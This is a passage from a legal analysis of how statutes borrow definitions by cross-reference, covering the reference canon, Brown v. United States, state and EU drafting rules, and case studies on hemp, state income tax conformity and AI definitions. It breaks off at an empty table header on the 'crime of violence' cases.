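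Hartnett traces the canon to a time when the United States had no code of laws. In February 1801 Congress gave a new court for the District of Columbia all the powers "by law vested in the circuit courts", whose jurisdiction it had widened earlier that month. The next year it repealed the wider jurisdiction but left the new court in place. In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Supreme Court held that the District's court kept the wider powers of 1801, as if Congress had written them out in full. Chief Justice Taney, dissenting, thought Congress had meant the court's powers to change with those of the other circuit courts.

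In 1891, J. G. Sutherland's treatise on statutes made this a general rule, under which every reference was static unless the legislature expressly provided otherwise. The second edition, in 1904, made an exception for references to the general law on a subject. Under that exception, *Kendall* would probably have been decided the other way, because the 1801 wording does not name a particular statute.

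Judges have since stretched the exception to cover a reference to a numbered section. In the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Reynaldo Rodriguez-Rodriguez* (1989), the Coast Guard had caught the defendant at sea with well over 1,000 kilograms of marijuana. The penalties for his offence were set by reference to a numbered section of a 1970 act, and he argued that this meant the 1970 penalties, at most five years. The court upheld a twelve-year sentence. It read the reference as general because Congress had re-enacted it and raised the penalties in the same 1986 act. A drafter who cites a section number therefore can't be sure whether courts will read the reference as frozen or moving.

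### *Brown v. United States*

In *Brown v. United States* (2024), the most prominent recent test of the canon, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a borrowed definition. The Armed Career Criminal Act sets a minimum sentence of fifteen years for people who illegally possess a gun after three convictions for serious crimes. A state drug conviction can count only if the offence involved a controlled substance "as defined in section 102 of the Controlled Substances Act". That section refers to five lists of drugs, which the Attorney General updates every year.

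A state drug conviction counts only if the state's definition of the drug matches the federal one, regardless of what the defendant actually sold. Justin Brown had Pennsylvania marijuana convictions, and in 2018 Congress exempted some hemp from the federal definition of marijuana. Eugene Jackson had Florida cocaine convictions from 1998 and 2004, and in 2015 the federal government stopped controlling a radioactive cocaine derivative used to diagnose Parkinson's disease. Neither defendant's convictions involved the exempted substance, but the state definitions no longer matched the federal ones.

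The parties disagreed about which date's lists applied. The government wanted the lists in force at the time of the state crime, Jackson wanted those at the time of the federal gun crime, and Brown wanted those at the time of sentencing. The Court agreed with the government by six votes to three. Justice Alito wrote the majority opinion, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Thomas, Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Barrett.

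Jackson had relied on the canon's rule for general references. Alito replied that it was hard to see the phrase about section 102 as "anything but a specific reference", which undermined her argument. But the rule for specific references, applied strictly, would have led to the lists from 1986, when Congress wrote the cross-reference, and the majority did not use those either. It decided the case on precedent, context and the act's purpose. In the majority's view, past crimes serve under the act to show how dangerous a person is, so the law at the time of those crimes applies.

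Justice Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Kagan and, for most of the opinion, Justice Gorsuch. She argued that courts have always read a cross-reference by inserting the other provision as it stands when the regulated conduct takes place. She added that the canon supported the same reading, because a reference that looks specific becomes general when the section it refers to depends on lists revised every year. She warned that the majority's approach would turn every amendment into "a jump ball".

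After *Brown*, it is uncertain whether a court will apply an amendment to a borrowed definition of AI and, if it does, which date's wording it will use, though the canon seemed to settle both questions. Suppose an employer uses a ranking tool in 2026, Congress amends the definition in 2027 and a rejected applicant sues in 2028. Even if the reference is plainly dynamic, the court could apply the wording in force in 2026 or in 2028. The 2026 wording is the natural choice for a duty on employers, since they had to know then whether they were covered, but a law with a different purpose might call for another date.

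### The case for reading every reference as dynamic

Hartnett points out that nobody in *Brown* applied the canon's rule for specific references. All nine justices, the government and both defendants chose lists later than those of 1986. Hartnett would therefore drop that rule, at least for federal statutes and court rules, and presume that every reference includes later amendments.

The argument is that the canon is a guide to ordinary meaning, so it should match how people write and read statutes now. Before the first codification in the 1870s, federal laws were arranged in the order Congress passed them. A judge in 1840 reading an 1832 law that referred to an 1815 law could put the two volumes side by side, and treating the reference as static spared the judge a search for amendments. Readers today open the U.S. Code and see the current text.

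Drafters' habits have changed too. Cross-references saved labour when copying meant scissors, paste and a printer's bill. Drafters can now copy a definition in a few clicks, and those who prefer a frozen reference can add "as it now exists on the date of enactment". The main reason left to use a bare reference is to keep two laws working together. Hartnett also fears that consistent static reading would disrupt the U.S. Code. For example, one section of the Federal Arbitration Act tells courts to enforce an award unless they set it aside under the next two sections. If Congress later added a ground for setting awards aside, a static reading of the older section's reference would not cover it.

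Under the proposal, if Congress repeals the source provision, the reference should mean the last version in force. If Congress renumbers it, the reference should mean the same provision under its new number.

Definitions may be the strongest case for the proposal. In the best-known modern treatise on canons, Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner leave out the reference canon, but they hold that a reference to a term defined by statute implicitly includes the words "as the definition may be amended from time to time". Hartnett retells their example, an 1887 Illinois law that required jury lists of all "electors" between certain ages. Women in Illinois gained the vote in 1913, but in 1925 the state's highest court still kept them off the lists because they had not been electors in 1887.

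Hartnett's reasoning fits the Senate's layoff-reporting bill well. Congress controls both that bill and the definition in 15 U.S.C. 9401, so a dynamic reading would not transfer power to anyone else. His reasoning fits less well where drafters borrow definitions out of habit. A cross-reference is good evidence that drafters wanted to keep up with changes to the source only if they thought about the choice, and Adams and colleagues found little sign of such thought in AI laws.

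Congress might sensibly amend 9401(3) for the sake of research coordination alone. A dynamic reference would then make the same change to the definition in every borrowing law, which would suit the purposes of some laws better and others worse. The Illinois case does not raise this problem, because "elector" meant a person entitled to vote in both laws and an outdated list would have served no purpose in the jury law.

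### Notice, accountability and delegated power

One argument for static reading is notice, the principle that people should be able to learn from an act what it requires. The New Mexico Supreme Court considered this at length in *State v. Armstrong* (1924), after the state's legislature tried to adopt the criminal provisions of the National Prohibition Act by reference. New Mexico's constitution forbids extending a law "by reference to its title only". Drawing on Arkansas cases, the court distinguished references for procedure, which are harmless, from references that give or take away substantial rights. The reason for the distinction is that legislators should be able to see from an act what they are voting on, and citizens what they gain or lose.

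A definition of AI decides who has a duty, so it belongs on the substantive side of that line. Yet the objection also applies to frozen references, because they don't show the reader the wording either. They may be worse for later readers, who will find only the current version of 9401(3) when they look it up online. An employer bound by a frozen reference would have to know that an earlier version applies and then find it. The majority in *Brown* thought the burden of finding old drug lists was "overstated", partly because the definitions of the common drugs seldom change. Definitions of AI may change more often. Concern for notice is therefore a good reason to copy the wording but a weak reason to freeze a reference.

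Accountability matters more when two governments are involved. Dorf (2008), in *Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law*, uses "foreign" for the law of any other jurisdiction, including another level of government in the same country. Dynamic incorporation can save effort, produce better rules and help governments that would all gain from acting together, but it also delegates lawmaking power. According to Dorf, the harder it is to undo, the closer it comes to a surrender of sovereignty, in which voters lose self-government.

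By that measure, a state risks little by referring to a federal definition, because its legislature can delete the reference with an ordinary bill. But someone has to notice the federal amendment first. Companies affected by the change are the most likely to notice, and those it releases from a duty have no reason to complain.

Divine (2020), in *Statutory Federalism and Criminal Law*, argues the opposite, that dynamic incorporation cures legislative inertia. Federal law often incorporates state law as it changes. The Assimilative Crimes Act, for example, makes it a federal offence to break state criminal law on a military base, and it applies the state law in force at the time of the conduct. Fifty state legislatures can therefore each update outdated parts of federal law without waiting for Congress. Divine also denies that this is unlawful delegation.

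The inertia argument has some force for AI, since a dynamic reference could bring a better definition into many state laws without each state having to pass a new bill. But Divine writes mainly about federal law that follows state law, where each legislature affects only its own state. When states follow federal law, one act of Congress changes the law in many states at once, including states whose legislatures would have rejected the change.

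Several American courts have treated moving references, which adopt future changes to the text they cite, as unconstitutional. In *State v. Johnson* (1970), the South Dakota Supreme Court considered a drug statute that covered, among other things, any substance that federal regulations designated as hallucinogenic. The court observed that the statute itself did not classify LSD as hallucinogenic, so nobody could tell whether the defendant was accused of a crime without reading the federal regulations. It held that the legislature had unlawfully delegated its power by trying to adopt all future changes to those regulations. In Ohio, the court in *State v. Gill* started from a strong presumption that legislation is constitutional and rejected a similar challenge to a statute that referred to federal law.

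South Dakota is not unusual. Rossi finds in *Dynamic Incorporation of Federal Law* that many state court decisions ban the adoption of future federal law outright, in fields such as tax, the environment and health. Rossi opposes such blanket bans and would have courts review particular uses afterwards. The decisions rest on the nondelegation doctrine, which limits a legislature's power to delegate its authority to others. Federal debate is mostly about delegation to agencies, but Silver (2022) shows in *Nondelegation in the States* that state courts apply the doctrine much more widely.

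Some lawyers also object to moving references in federal law. The Lacey Act makes it an offence to trade in wildlife or plants obtained in breach of another country's laws. An article from the Federalist Society argues that the act unconstitutionally delegates federal lawmaking to foreign officials, and reports that one appeals court did not require the foreign law to be valid in its own country.

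The delegation objection is stronger the more the other body can change. In South Dakota, each drug that federal officials added to their list created a new state crime. An amendment to a definition of AI can also bring new people under a penalty, but it does not change the state's operative provisions, so the state still decides what those people must do. In any case, a judge worried about delegation can easily save the statute by reading the reference as static, though this can freeze a definition that its drafters meant to keep up to date.

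### The answer depends on the place

Several states have replaced the canon with a statute. The Arizona Legislature's *Adopting statute by reference; subsequent amendments* extends every reference to all later amendments, revisions and re-enactments. Oregon's rule, in FindLaw's *Oregon Revised Statutes § 174.060*, expressly treats general and specific references alike, but makes an exception for a source that has become "substantially different in the nature of its essential provisions". Pennsylvania's rule, in PocketLaw's *References to statutes and regulations*, covers references to regulations as well as statutes, and includes any new law that replaces the old one.

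New Mexico's legislature wrote a narrower rule, which Justia's *Incorporation by reference* (2018) reproduces. Under this rule, a reference to one of the state's procedural statutes is dynamic. The limit to procedural statutes resembles the distinction in *Armstrong*. The rule does not mention references to the state's other statutes or to federal law.

California relies on case law. A 1989 appeal decision, *In re Oluwa*, quoted by the legal research service Alexi, repeats a rule from 1948. A specific reference adopts the source's provisions "in the form in which they exist at the time", while a general reference also includes later changes, including repeal.

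| Place | Form of the rule | Reference to a numbered section | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Statute | Dynamic | None in the text |
| Oregon | Statute | Dynamic | Not if the source becomes "substantially different", or the legislature specifically expresses another intent |
| Pennsylvania | Statute | Dynamic | Not if language or context clearly fixes the date; applies to statutes since July 1971 |
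| New Mexico | Statute | Dynamic for the state's own procedural statutes | Silent on other statutes and on federal law |
| California | Case law | Static | References to a general body of law are dynamic |
| EU | Drafting guide | Dynamic between EU acts | Not if the act states otherwise |

California's rule creates a problem for AB 2885's single definition, which four other sections refer to by number. If the legislature later changed that definition, the 1948 formula suggests that the four sections would keep the 2024 wording, and California would again have two definitions. A court could avoid this by following the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning, because one act created all five provisions as parts of a single scheme. That is probably the better reading, but the legislature could have removed the doubt by adding "as amended" to the references.

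State constitutions can also restrict references to other laws. Hartnett quotes New Jersey's, which forbids making an existing law part of a new act "except by inserting it in such act". Read literally, that permits only copying. Arizona has a statute on references, but it leaves some constitutional questions open. The Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that considers borrowing federal standards unconstitutional, reports that the state's supreme court asked the parties in a dispute over prison officers' overtime to address the use of such standards. An agency had adopted them without the legislature's instruction, so the objection is stronger there than it would be against a definition that legislators had voted for.

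Under the *Joint Practical Guide*, which the EU institutions wrote for their drafters, a reference from one EU act to another is dynamic unless the referring act states otherwise. If lawmakers replace the source act, the reference means the new act. If they repeal it without a replacement, readers have to fill the gap by interpretation. The guide tells drafters to consider the effect of future amendments before making a reference, and not to renumber articles, because other acts may refer to them. For a static reference, it recommends naming the source act together with the particular amending act.

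By this convention, the withdrawn AI Liability Directive's reference to the AI Act would have been dynamic, so any change to Article 3(1) of the Act would also have changed which victims got help with their evidence.

The guide treats sources outside EU law with more caution. It advises drafters to specify whether a reference to a non-EU act is static or dynamic. To make a non-binding text binding, they should write out its terms as far as possible, especially if they want to keep control of the wording. The AI Act's drafters did this with the OECD's definition, so a further revision by the OECD would not change Article 3(1).

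### One clause in three states

Suppose Arizona, Oregon and California each enact the same law in 2025, requiring employers to tell job applicants when artificial intelligence ranks them. The law says that "artificial intelligence has the meaning given in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3)". In 2027 Congress replaces "human-defined objectives" in that definition with the OECD's phrase "explicit or implicit objectives", so that federal research programmes will include highly autonomous agents.

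In 2028 an employer's recruiting agent creates a second agent for its own purposes and has it rank the applicants. No person gives the second agent an objective. It is doubtful whether the old federal wording covers the second agent, but the new wording does.

| State | Wording that applies in 2028 | Must the employer tell applicants? |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Probably the new | Probably |
| Oregon | The new, unless the change is substantial | Depends largely on what the old phrase meant |
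| California | Probably the old | Doubtful |

In Arizona the new wording applies as soon as it takes effect, although no Arizona legislator has voted on it. The employer has two arguments left. One is that "a statute" in Arizona's rule means only an Arizona statute, which the rule's text neither confirms nor rules out. The other is that the legislature is not allowed to give Congress the power to change Arizona law.

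To keep the old wording under Oregon's exception, the employer has to show that the amendment made the federal definition substantially different. An applicant will reply that Congress only clarified what the phrase had always meant. If the applicant is right, the old wording covered the second agent anyway. If the old phrase was as narrow as the employer claims, the change is larger and the exception is more likely to apply. The outcome will therefore probably depend on how the court reads the old wording, even though Congress has deleted it.

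California courts would most likely apply the 2025 wording, because the clause cites a numbered paragraph. To get the new wording, an applicant would have to persuade a court that the reference was general. That reading would raise the delegation problem, and *Why Incorporation May Be Unconstitutional* (2013) reports that no California court had ever approved the adoption of future law by reference. An employer with offices in all three states would have to work with two definitions under one section number, and might not know which applied in Oregon.

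The states' positions would be reversed if Congress narrowed the definition instead. Suppose it limited 9401(3) to models above a computing threshold, to direct research money to large projects. Most hiring software would fall below the threshold, so Arizona's applicants would lose their right to be told, even though Arizona had not debated the change. California's applicants would keep it. Oregon's probably would too, because a definition that depends on computing power is substantially different from one that depends on what a system does.

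## What happened to borrowing laws when the source text was amended

Congress has not yet rewritten the AI definition in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), so the employers in the three-state example are invented. But it has rewritten the federal definition of hemp, which other laws also borrow. Hemp and marijuana are the same plant species, and since 2018 a definition in a farm statute has separated the legal crop from the illegal drug.

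### Hemp: a farm definition in drug and tax law

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the main federal drug law, controls marijuana and, separately, tetrahydrocannabinols (THC), a group of compounds that includes the plant's main intoxicant. In 2018 Congress decided to let farmers grow cannabis for fibre, food and non-intoxicating extracts. It defined hemp in 7 U.S.C. 1639o as cannabis with no more than 0.3 per cent of one compound, delta-9 THC, by dry weight, and excluded hemp from the drug act by referring to that section. In the U.S. Code the definition begins "In this subchapter", meaning the subchapter on hemp production. Section 238(g), the defence definition of AI, has a similar opening, and drafters have borrowed it just as freely.

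The definition suited crops better than edible products. Inspectors test the plant before harvest, and 0.3 per cent delta-9 THC is very little in a plant. In a 5-gram gummy, however, it is 15 milligrams (ignoring moisture), three times what Minnesota allows in a serving. The limit also covered only delta-9 THC, so manufacturers converted lawful hemp extracts into other intoxicating compounds, such as delta-8 THC. According to CSG Midwest's *‘Farm Bill loophole’ has led to a booming industry for hemp-derived products* (2026), a market research firm put sales of intoxicating hemp products at $21 billion. All US hemp production in 2024 was worth $445 million. Retail sales and farm output are not strictly comparable, but the definition clearly had its main commercial effect in a market that Congress had not planned for.

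Congress narrowed the definition on 12 November 2025, in a law that funded the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Statutory Definition of Hemp and Implications for Agricultural Policy* (2026), written by Congress's own nonpartisan staff, sets out the new text. The 0.3 per cent limit now applies to total THC, including an acid in the raw plant that turns into THC when heated. The definition also excludes:

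- products with cannabinoids (the plant's characteristic compounds) that cannabis cannot naturally produce;
- products with cannabinoids that cannabis can produce but that somebody made outside the plant;
- finished products with more than 0.4 milligrams of THC and similar compounds per container.

Congress gave businesses a year to prepare and then postponed most of the change. President Trump signed the postponement on 2 September 2026, a day after the House approved it, according to *Congress Approves Funding Bill Delaying Intoxicating Hemp Ban* (2026) by NORML, a group that campaigns for marijuana reform. Angell's *First Phase Of Renewed Federal Hemp Product Ban Takes Effect* (2026) reported that only the first exclusion took effect on 12 November 2026. The rest is due on 11 December. In Cannabis Law Report's *Most of the federal hemp ban delayed until December 11*, the industry lawyer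 Rod Kight gives the example of raw cannabis flower that is rich in the acid but low in delta-9 THC, which can still count as hemp on 10 December but is marijuana the next day.

#### Whether the change reaches drug law

The amendment changed the farm definition of hemp but not the wording of the drug act. It still affects drug law because the drug act excludes "hemp", so a product that no longer meets the farm definition loses the exclusion. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Federal Definition of Hemp* (2025) calls the amendment "an exception to the exceptions". A shop can become a seller of a controlled substance while selling the same drink as before.

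That conclusion depends on a dynamic reading of the reference. Under the strict form of the reference canon, the drug act would keep the 2018 definition because it cites a numbered section, and the drink would remain lawful. The Congressional Research Service does not raise this possibility, and the industry has spent a year lobbying on the assumption that the change carries over. That assumption is probably right, because a court would see that a single 2018 act created both the definition and the exclusion, and a similar link persuaded the Eleventh Circuit in its marijuana case. A static reading would also defeat the purpose of the narrowing, which the Senate Appropriations Committee said was to stop unregulated sales of intoxicating products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Change to Federal Definition of Hemp and Implications for Federal Enforcement* (2025). But a defendant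 facing prison would have good reason to point out that the committee's statement is evidence of what Congress wanted in 2025, not of what it meant in 2018.

The new definition also relies on terms that officials have yet to define. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration 90 days to list the cannabinoids that cannabis can naturally produce and those with effects like THC's, and to clarify what counts as a "container". According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency had published none of this by mid-August 2026, six months after the deadline and three months before the first exclusion took effect. Manufacturers had to judge for themselves whether the plant could make their ingredients.

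The narrower definition of hemp will also change the effect of other rules that depend on it. NORML points to a federal programme that gives eligible Medicare patients access to hemp products with up to 3 milligrams of THC, many of which would become illegal under the new limit. The 2018 farm act forbids states to block shipments of hemp through their territory, and that rule will protect fewer products. However, each year since the 2015 budget, Congress has barred the Justice Department from using its funds to stop states from carrying out their own medical marijuana laws. The Congressional Research Service expects this protection to extend to former hemp products, if people use them medically and follow state law.

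It is uncertain whether police and prosecutors will enforce the change. Federal authorities have mostly left state-licensed marijuana sellers alone, partly because they lack resources, and may treat hemp sellers the same way.

#### The tax bill of a business that nobody prosecutes

Tax law does not depend on prosecution in the same way. Section 280E of the federal tax code denies deductions and credits to a business that traffics in drugs on Schedule I or II, the two strictest lists in the drug act. Lange explains in *Will States Abandon Their Hemp Regulatory Frameworks* that a seller whose products fall outside the new definition of hemp would be trafficking in a Schedule I drug and could no longer deduct wages, rent or insurance. Section 280E does not mention hemp, but it relies on the drug act's schedules, which in turn rely on the farm act's definition of hemp.

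A business may still subtract what it paid for the goods it sells. The following figures are for an invented company that sells only hemp drinks above the new limit and pays the 21 per cent federal corporate rate.

| | Drinks count as hemp | Drinks count as marijuana |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cost of stock | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Wages, rent and insurance | $300,000 | $300,000, not deductible |
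| Taxable income | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Federal tax | $21,000 | $84,000 |
| Left after tax | $79,000 | $16,000 |

The tax has quadrupled, although the company's sales and costs are the same. If wages and rent had been $20,000 higher, the company would have lost money after tax.

The Internal Revenue Service anticipated the change. *Hemp's Tax Plot Twist*, from Holland & Hart, a law firm that advises cannabis businesses, describes the agency's training materials, which one of the firm's lawyers obtained through a freedom of information request. In a slide from January 2026, the agency told staff that hemp was legal but that this was "set to change later in 2026". In other slides, it said hemp was outside section 280E and told examiners to "prepare alternative positions" in case the law changed. The firm warns that even a short time on Schedule I or II could bring hemp businesses within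 the section, so a ban could have tax consequences even if Congress reversed it after a few weeks.

A second change in drug law came in April 2026, when the Justice Department moved some marijuana to Schedule III, which section 280E does not cover. According to Thomson Reuters' *Dems Push for IRS Guidance on Cannabis Business Tax Treatment*, the order applies to approved medicines and to marijuana under a state medical licence, while other marijuana stays on Schedule I. A licensed medical dispensary could therefore deduct its rent, while a grocer that sold weak hemp drinks could not deduct the costs of that trade. There is no obvious tax-policy reason for this difference. It arose because lawmakers and officials separately changed two definitions outside the tax code.

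#### States with their own definitions

States can keep a product lawful under their own law, but they cannot change its status under federal law. How far a state's law diverges from federal law depends on how the state defined hemp.

| State | Definition | Position once the main federal change applies |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Follows the federal percentage only if it is more permissive | Keeps the delta-9 test |
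| Minnesota | Own category of "lower-potency hemp edibles" | Products stay lawful in the state; many become illegal federally |
| Ohio and North Dakota | Own limit on total THC, adopted earlier | Matches the new federal percentage |
| Illinois | Bill to match the new federal definition, awaiting signature in June 2026 | Would match |

Wisconsin's definition of hemp is an unusual dynamic reference because it is designed to follow federal law in only one direction. Otis (2026), in *Change to Federal Definition of “Hemp”*, a briefing for the state's legislators, explains that the state limit would rise if the federal limit rose but does not fall with it. Wisconsin has a second link to federal law. When a state board receives notice that federal authorities have added a substance to the drug schedules, moved it or removed it, the board must treat the substance as federal law does unless someone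 objects. Otis thinks this link probably does not bring the new federal definition into state law either, because Congress changed a farm definition that the drug act cites and left the schedules alone.

The US Department of Agriculture licenses Wisconsin's hemp growers, so they probably have to meet the narrower federal definition to keep their licences. Shops can still argue that their products are lawful hemp under state law, but they have to decide how much risk to accept under federal law.

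Minnesota's regulator tells businesses much the same in *Federal Hemp Changes*. The state's licences and product types stay as they are, but sellers may lose federal tax deductions and access to banks. CSG Midwest puts the state's limit at 50 milligrams per package, 125 times the new federal one. The state's separate definition protects its policy from a federal amendment only where state law decides the matter.

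Matching the federal text also carries a risk, because the text may change again. Several state attorneys general opposed any delay, and the Congressional Research Service reports the argument that states had already changed their laws to fit the new definition. If Illinois has copied the wording and Congress replaces it, Illinois law will no longer match federal law.

#### No repair yet

So far Congress has only delayed the problem, not fixed it. On 17 November, Senators Tim Sheehy and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Hemp Guardrails Act, which would regulate the products and avert the ban (Cannabis Business Times, *US Senators Finalize Plan to Rescue Hemp Products From Ban*, 2026). Two Republican senators replied that they would oppose any government funding bill that kept the products legal (Angell, *GOP Senators Say They'll Try To Block Any Government Funding Bill*, 2026). On 1 December,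 the main part of the ban was still due to take effect the following week, and farmers from 13 states were asking Congress to stop it (Angell, *Hemp Farmers Plead With Congress To Delay THC Product Ban*, 2026). Three days later, Senator Rand Paul and Representative James Comer asked the president to press for a one-year delay (quoted in Cohen, *BGOV Budget*, 2026).

Another proposed bill would defer to each state's definition of hemp. In Wisconsin, this could make the definitions circular, because the federal definition would refer to the state's, which partly refers to the federal one.

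### State income taxes: a reference that legislators watch

States have far more experience with borrowing in income tax law. Forty-one states tax wages, and most start from a figure on the taxpayer's federal return so they don't have to write their own definition of income. In 2025 about twenty states followed the federal tax code automatically as Congress amended it. Nearly as many followed the code as it stood on a fixed date, which their legislatures move forward from time to time. A few, including Pennsylvania, mostly define income for themselves. The first group uses dynamic references and the second uses static ones, usually in express words, so the reference canon is rarely needed. Arizona's general rule makes references dynamic, but its tax law specifies a date.

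In July 2025 Congress passed a tax act that, among other things, created temporary deductions for tips and overtime pay and let businesses deduct the cost of equipment and research sooner. A state with a dynamic reference to federal tax law could lose revenue without having voted on the changes. If a worker deducts $2,000 of overtime pay and the state's rate is 4 per cent, the state loses $80.

Even among the automatic states, the effect depended on which federal figure they had borrowed. The overtime deduction comes after "adjusted gross income" on the federal return but before "taxable income". It therefore did not carry over to New York and Illinois, which start from adjusted gross income, but would have carried over to Colorado, which starts from taxable income.

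In spring 2025, before Congress had finished, Colorado passed a law requiring taxpayers to add the overtime deduction back when calculating their state tax, starting in 2026. The state kept its reference to federal law but blocked one of its effects. Michigan did something similar for businesses in October 2025, when it stopped following several of the faster federal deductions. Its corporate tax had let companies choose between the federal code as of a fixed date and the current code, so they could pick the cheaper version.

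California's income tax shows the opposite risk. For ten years it followed the federal code as it stood on 1 January 2015, except where legislators updated individual provisions. Taxpayers had to work with federal rules that Congress had since replaced. A 2025 act moved the date to 1 January 2025, which was still too early to include that summer's federal changes.

These repairs worked because state officials were watching for federal tax changes. State revenue departments estimate what a federal tax bill will cost, and governors who have to balance a budget read the estimates. An amendment to a definition of AI might change who has to audit a hiring tool, but it would seldom cause a noticeable budget shortfall. A state that adopted a dynamic reference to a federal AI definition would be as exposed to federal amendments as the states that borrow federal tax law, but less likely to notice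 them.

### AI: a reference to a text that stayed still

Congress based its 2020 definition of AI on the OECD's 2019 wording. When the OECD revised that wording in November 2023, the definition in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) did not change, because the statute has no legal link to the OECD's Recommendation. The United States supports the Recommendation as an OECD member, so it has endorsed the revised definition internationally while its own statute still uses one based on the 2019 wording.

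Later American texts borrowed the copy by reference. Some did so well after the revision:

- Executive Order 14179 of January 2025, which set out President Trump's policy of removing barriers to AI development;
- Executive Order 14277 of April 2025, on AI education in schools;
- the Senate's layoff-reporting bill of November 2025.

The layoff bill takes its definition of AI from 9401(3), which took its wording from an earlier text. A 2023 amendment removed the phrase "human-defined objectives" from the earlier text, but 9401(3) has not changed. The bill would therefore keep the phrase even if every court read references to 9401(3) as dynamic, because a dynamic reference follows only the text it cites. A drafter who cites the federal definition to stay current still gets the wording from before the 2023 amendment.

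The harm so far is probably small. The two executive orders mainly direct federal agencies, which can treat an agent as AI without a lawsuit over subgoals. The layoff bill could do more harm if it passed, because employers would have a motive to argue about the phrase. AB 2885 already uses the OECD's newer wording, so an employer in California may face different definitions in state and federal law.

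Congress could fix the federal wording by amending a single paragraph, which is the main advantage of defining AI by reference. But the hemp episode suggests that Congress should first list the laws that refer to that paragraph, so it knows what it would be changing.

### The EU: the main definition stayed and a companion term moved

In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act through Regulation 2026/1744. The amendment left the definition of "AI system" in Article 3(1) unchanged but narrowed "safety component", a term that helps decide which AI systems are high-risk. As enacted in 2024, the Act defined a safety component as a part that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

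The EU's civil aviation regulation, Regulation 2018/1139, borrows the term. The AI Act's high-risk requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality and human oversight, do not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, provisions in the aviation regulation require the Commission to take them into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components "within the meaning of" the AI Act. The 2024 Act inserted the first of these provisions, and the 2026 regulation added more.

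Because the reference has no date, it is dynamic under the EU institutions' drafting guide, and the narrower definition applies to the older aviation provisions as well as the new ones. For example, an AI program that tells an airline when to service its engines would be a safety component under the 2024 wording if its failure could endanger passengers. If the new wording leaves it out, the Commission no longer has to consider the Act's requirements when it writes rules for such programs. Aviation law could still regulate them on its own terms, but a change to a definition in another act would have removed a duty from aviation law.

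Here the same legislature amended the source and the borrowing law in one regulation. That does not guarantee that anyone checked each older reference, but the legislators were at least voting on changes to both laws. Congress did not do the same for hemp and section 280E.

The 2026 regulation treated machinery differently, moving it out of the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements and leaving it to machinery's own rules. The machinery regulation, Regulation 2023/1230, also uses the term "safety component", but its definition covers only a component that a company sells independently and that the machine does not need in order to work. Software that stops a saw when it detects a hand is a safety component under the AI Act whether it is built into the saw or sold as an add-on, because stopping the saw is a safety function. Under the machinery definition, only the add-on qualifies. Because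 the two definitions are separate, amending the AI Act's does not change the machinery regulation's, and a manufacturer cannot assume that a component that qualifies under one law also qualifies under the other.

Anyone who borrows from the AI Act risks missing relevant changes if they watch only Article 3(1), which defines an AI system. That definition did not change in July 2026, so a law that refers to "AI systems" within the meaning of the Act has the same scope as before. But a law that refers to the Act's "high-risk AI systems" may now cover fewer systems.

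### How far the cases carry over to AI definitions

None of the four episodes directly tests the central risk, in which a legislature rewrites a definition of AI and a law that imposes duties on private companies changes automatically as a result. The OECD's revision comes closest in subject, but the earlier text had been copied rather than referenced, so the revision did not carry over automatically. The European case involved a dynamic reference, but to a companion term rather than AI itself.

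Hemp is the most dramatic case, but it is easy to misuse as evidence. Congress intended the change to drug law. The tax effect is better evidence that an amendment can reach further than its purpose requires, although some legislators may have welcomed it. Hemp's legal boundary is also a number that a laboratory can measure, whereas replacing "human-defined objectives" would leave far more room for argument, as in the Oregon example. The effects of amending an AI definition would probably be less sudden than hemp's and harder to detect.

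These cases don't show how often borrowing goes wrong, because an amendment that did no harm to a borrowing law would get little news coverage, whereas hemp attracted lobbyists and tax changes attract accountants. They do show that amending a source text can cause problems for laws that borrow from it, whether the reference is fixed to one version or updates automatically. California's taxpayers spent a decade with a frozen version of the code, and hemp sellers had a year to prepare for a change that applied to them automatically. The cases also cover only changes that lawmakers made openly. Courts can change what a borrowed term covers without any amendment for people to notice, as they have with "personal data" in EU law.

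## What happened when courts and regulators interpreted a shared definition

A court's interpretation of a definition can change what the definition covers, even though its text stays the same. If another law shares the definition, that law's scope may change too, even if nobody in the case considered that law.

How a law borrows a definition matters less when a court interprets the definition than when a legislature amends it. If the law refers to the definition in another law, a ruling on that definition normally affects both. This is true even if the reference is fixed to the wording on a certain date, because a court that interprets the 2020 wording in 2028 is deciding what it has meant since 2020. If the law copies the definition instead, a ruling on the original does not strictly bind a court that interprets the copy. But lawyers will cite the ruling, and a judge needs some reason to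 read the same words differently.

Some courts insist that a shared definition has the same meaning everywhere, while others let the meaning vary with each law's purpose. In *Leocal v. Ashcroft* (2004), an immigration case about drunk driving, the U.S. Supreme Court said it had to read a definition from criminal law consistently in criminal and non-criminal cases. It said this meant applying the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

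Requiring a shared definition to mean the same thing in every law has drawbacks, and so does letting its meaning vary. Suppose a state uses one definition of AI for an inventory of government software and for a crime of making deepfakes, and a defendant persuades a court to read "infers" narrowly. If that reading applies everywhere, the inventory will list fewer programs, even though leniency towards defendants is no reason to shorten it. If the meaning can vary, the inventory stays complete, but a company can no longer learn from a ruling on one law what the same words mean in another.

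### "Crime of violence": similar words in four laws

The federal criminal code's definition of a "crime of violence" has two parts. One covers offences that include the use or threat of force. The other, the residual clause, covers any other felony that "by its nature" involves a substantial risk that the offender will use force. Immigration law incorporates the whole definition by reference, and a non-citizen convicted of such a crime and sentenced to at least a year in prison faces almost certain deportation.

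James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident from the Philippines, had two burglary convictions in California. While he was appealing against deportation, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a similar residual clause in the Armed Career Criminal Act, the law at issue in *Brown*. In *Sessions, Attorney General v. Dimaya* (2018), five of the nine justices held that the clause in the criminal code had the same defect. Under both clauses, judges had to ignore what the offender had done, imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime and decide whether that case was risky enough. Neither clause set a precise level of risk or gave judges a reliable way to identify the ordinary case.

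| Law | Source of the clause | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
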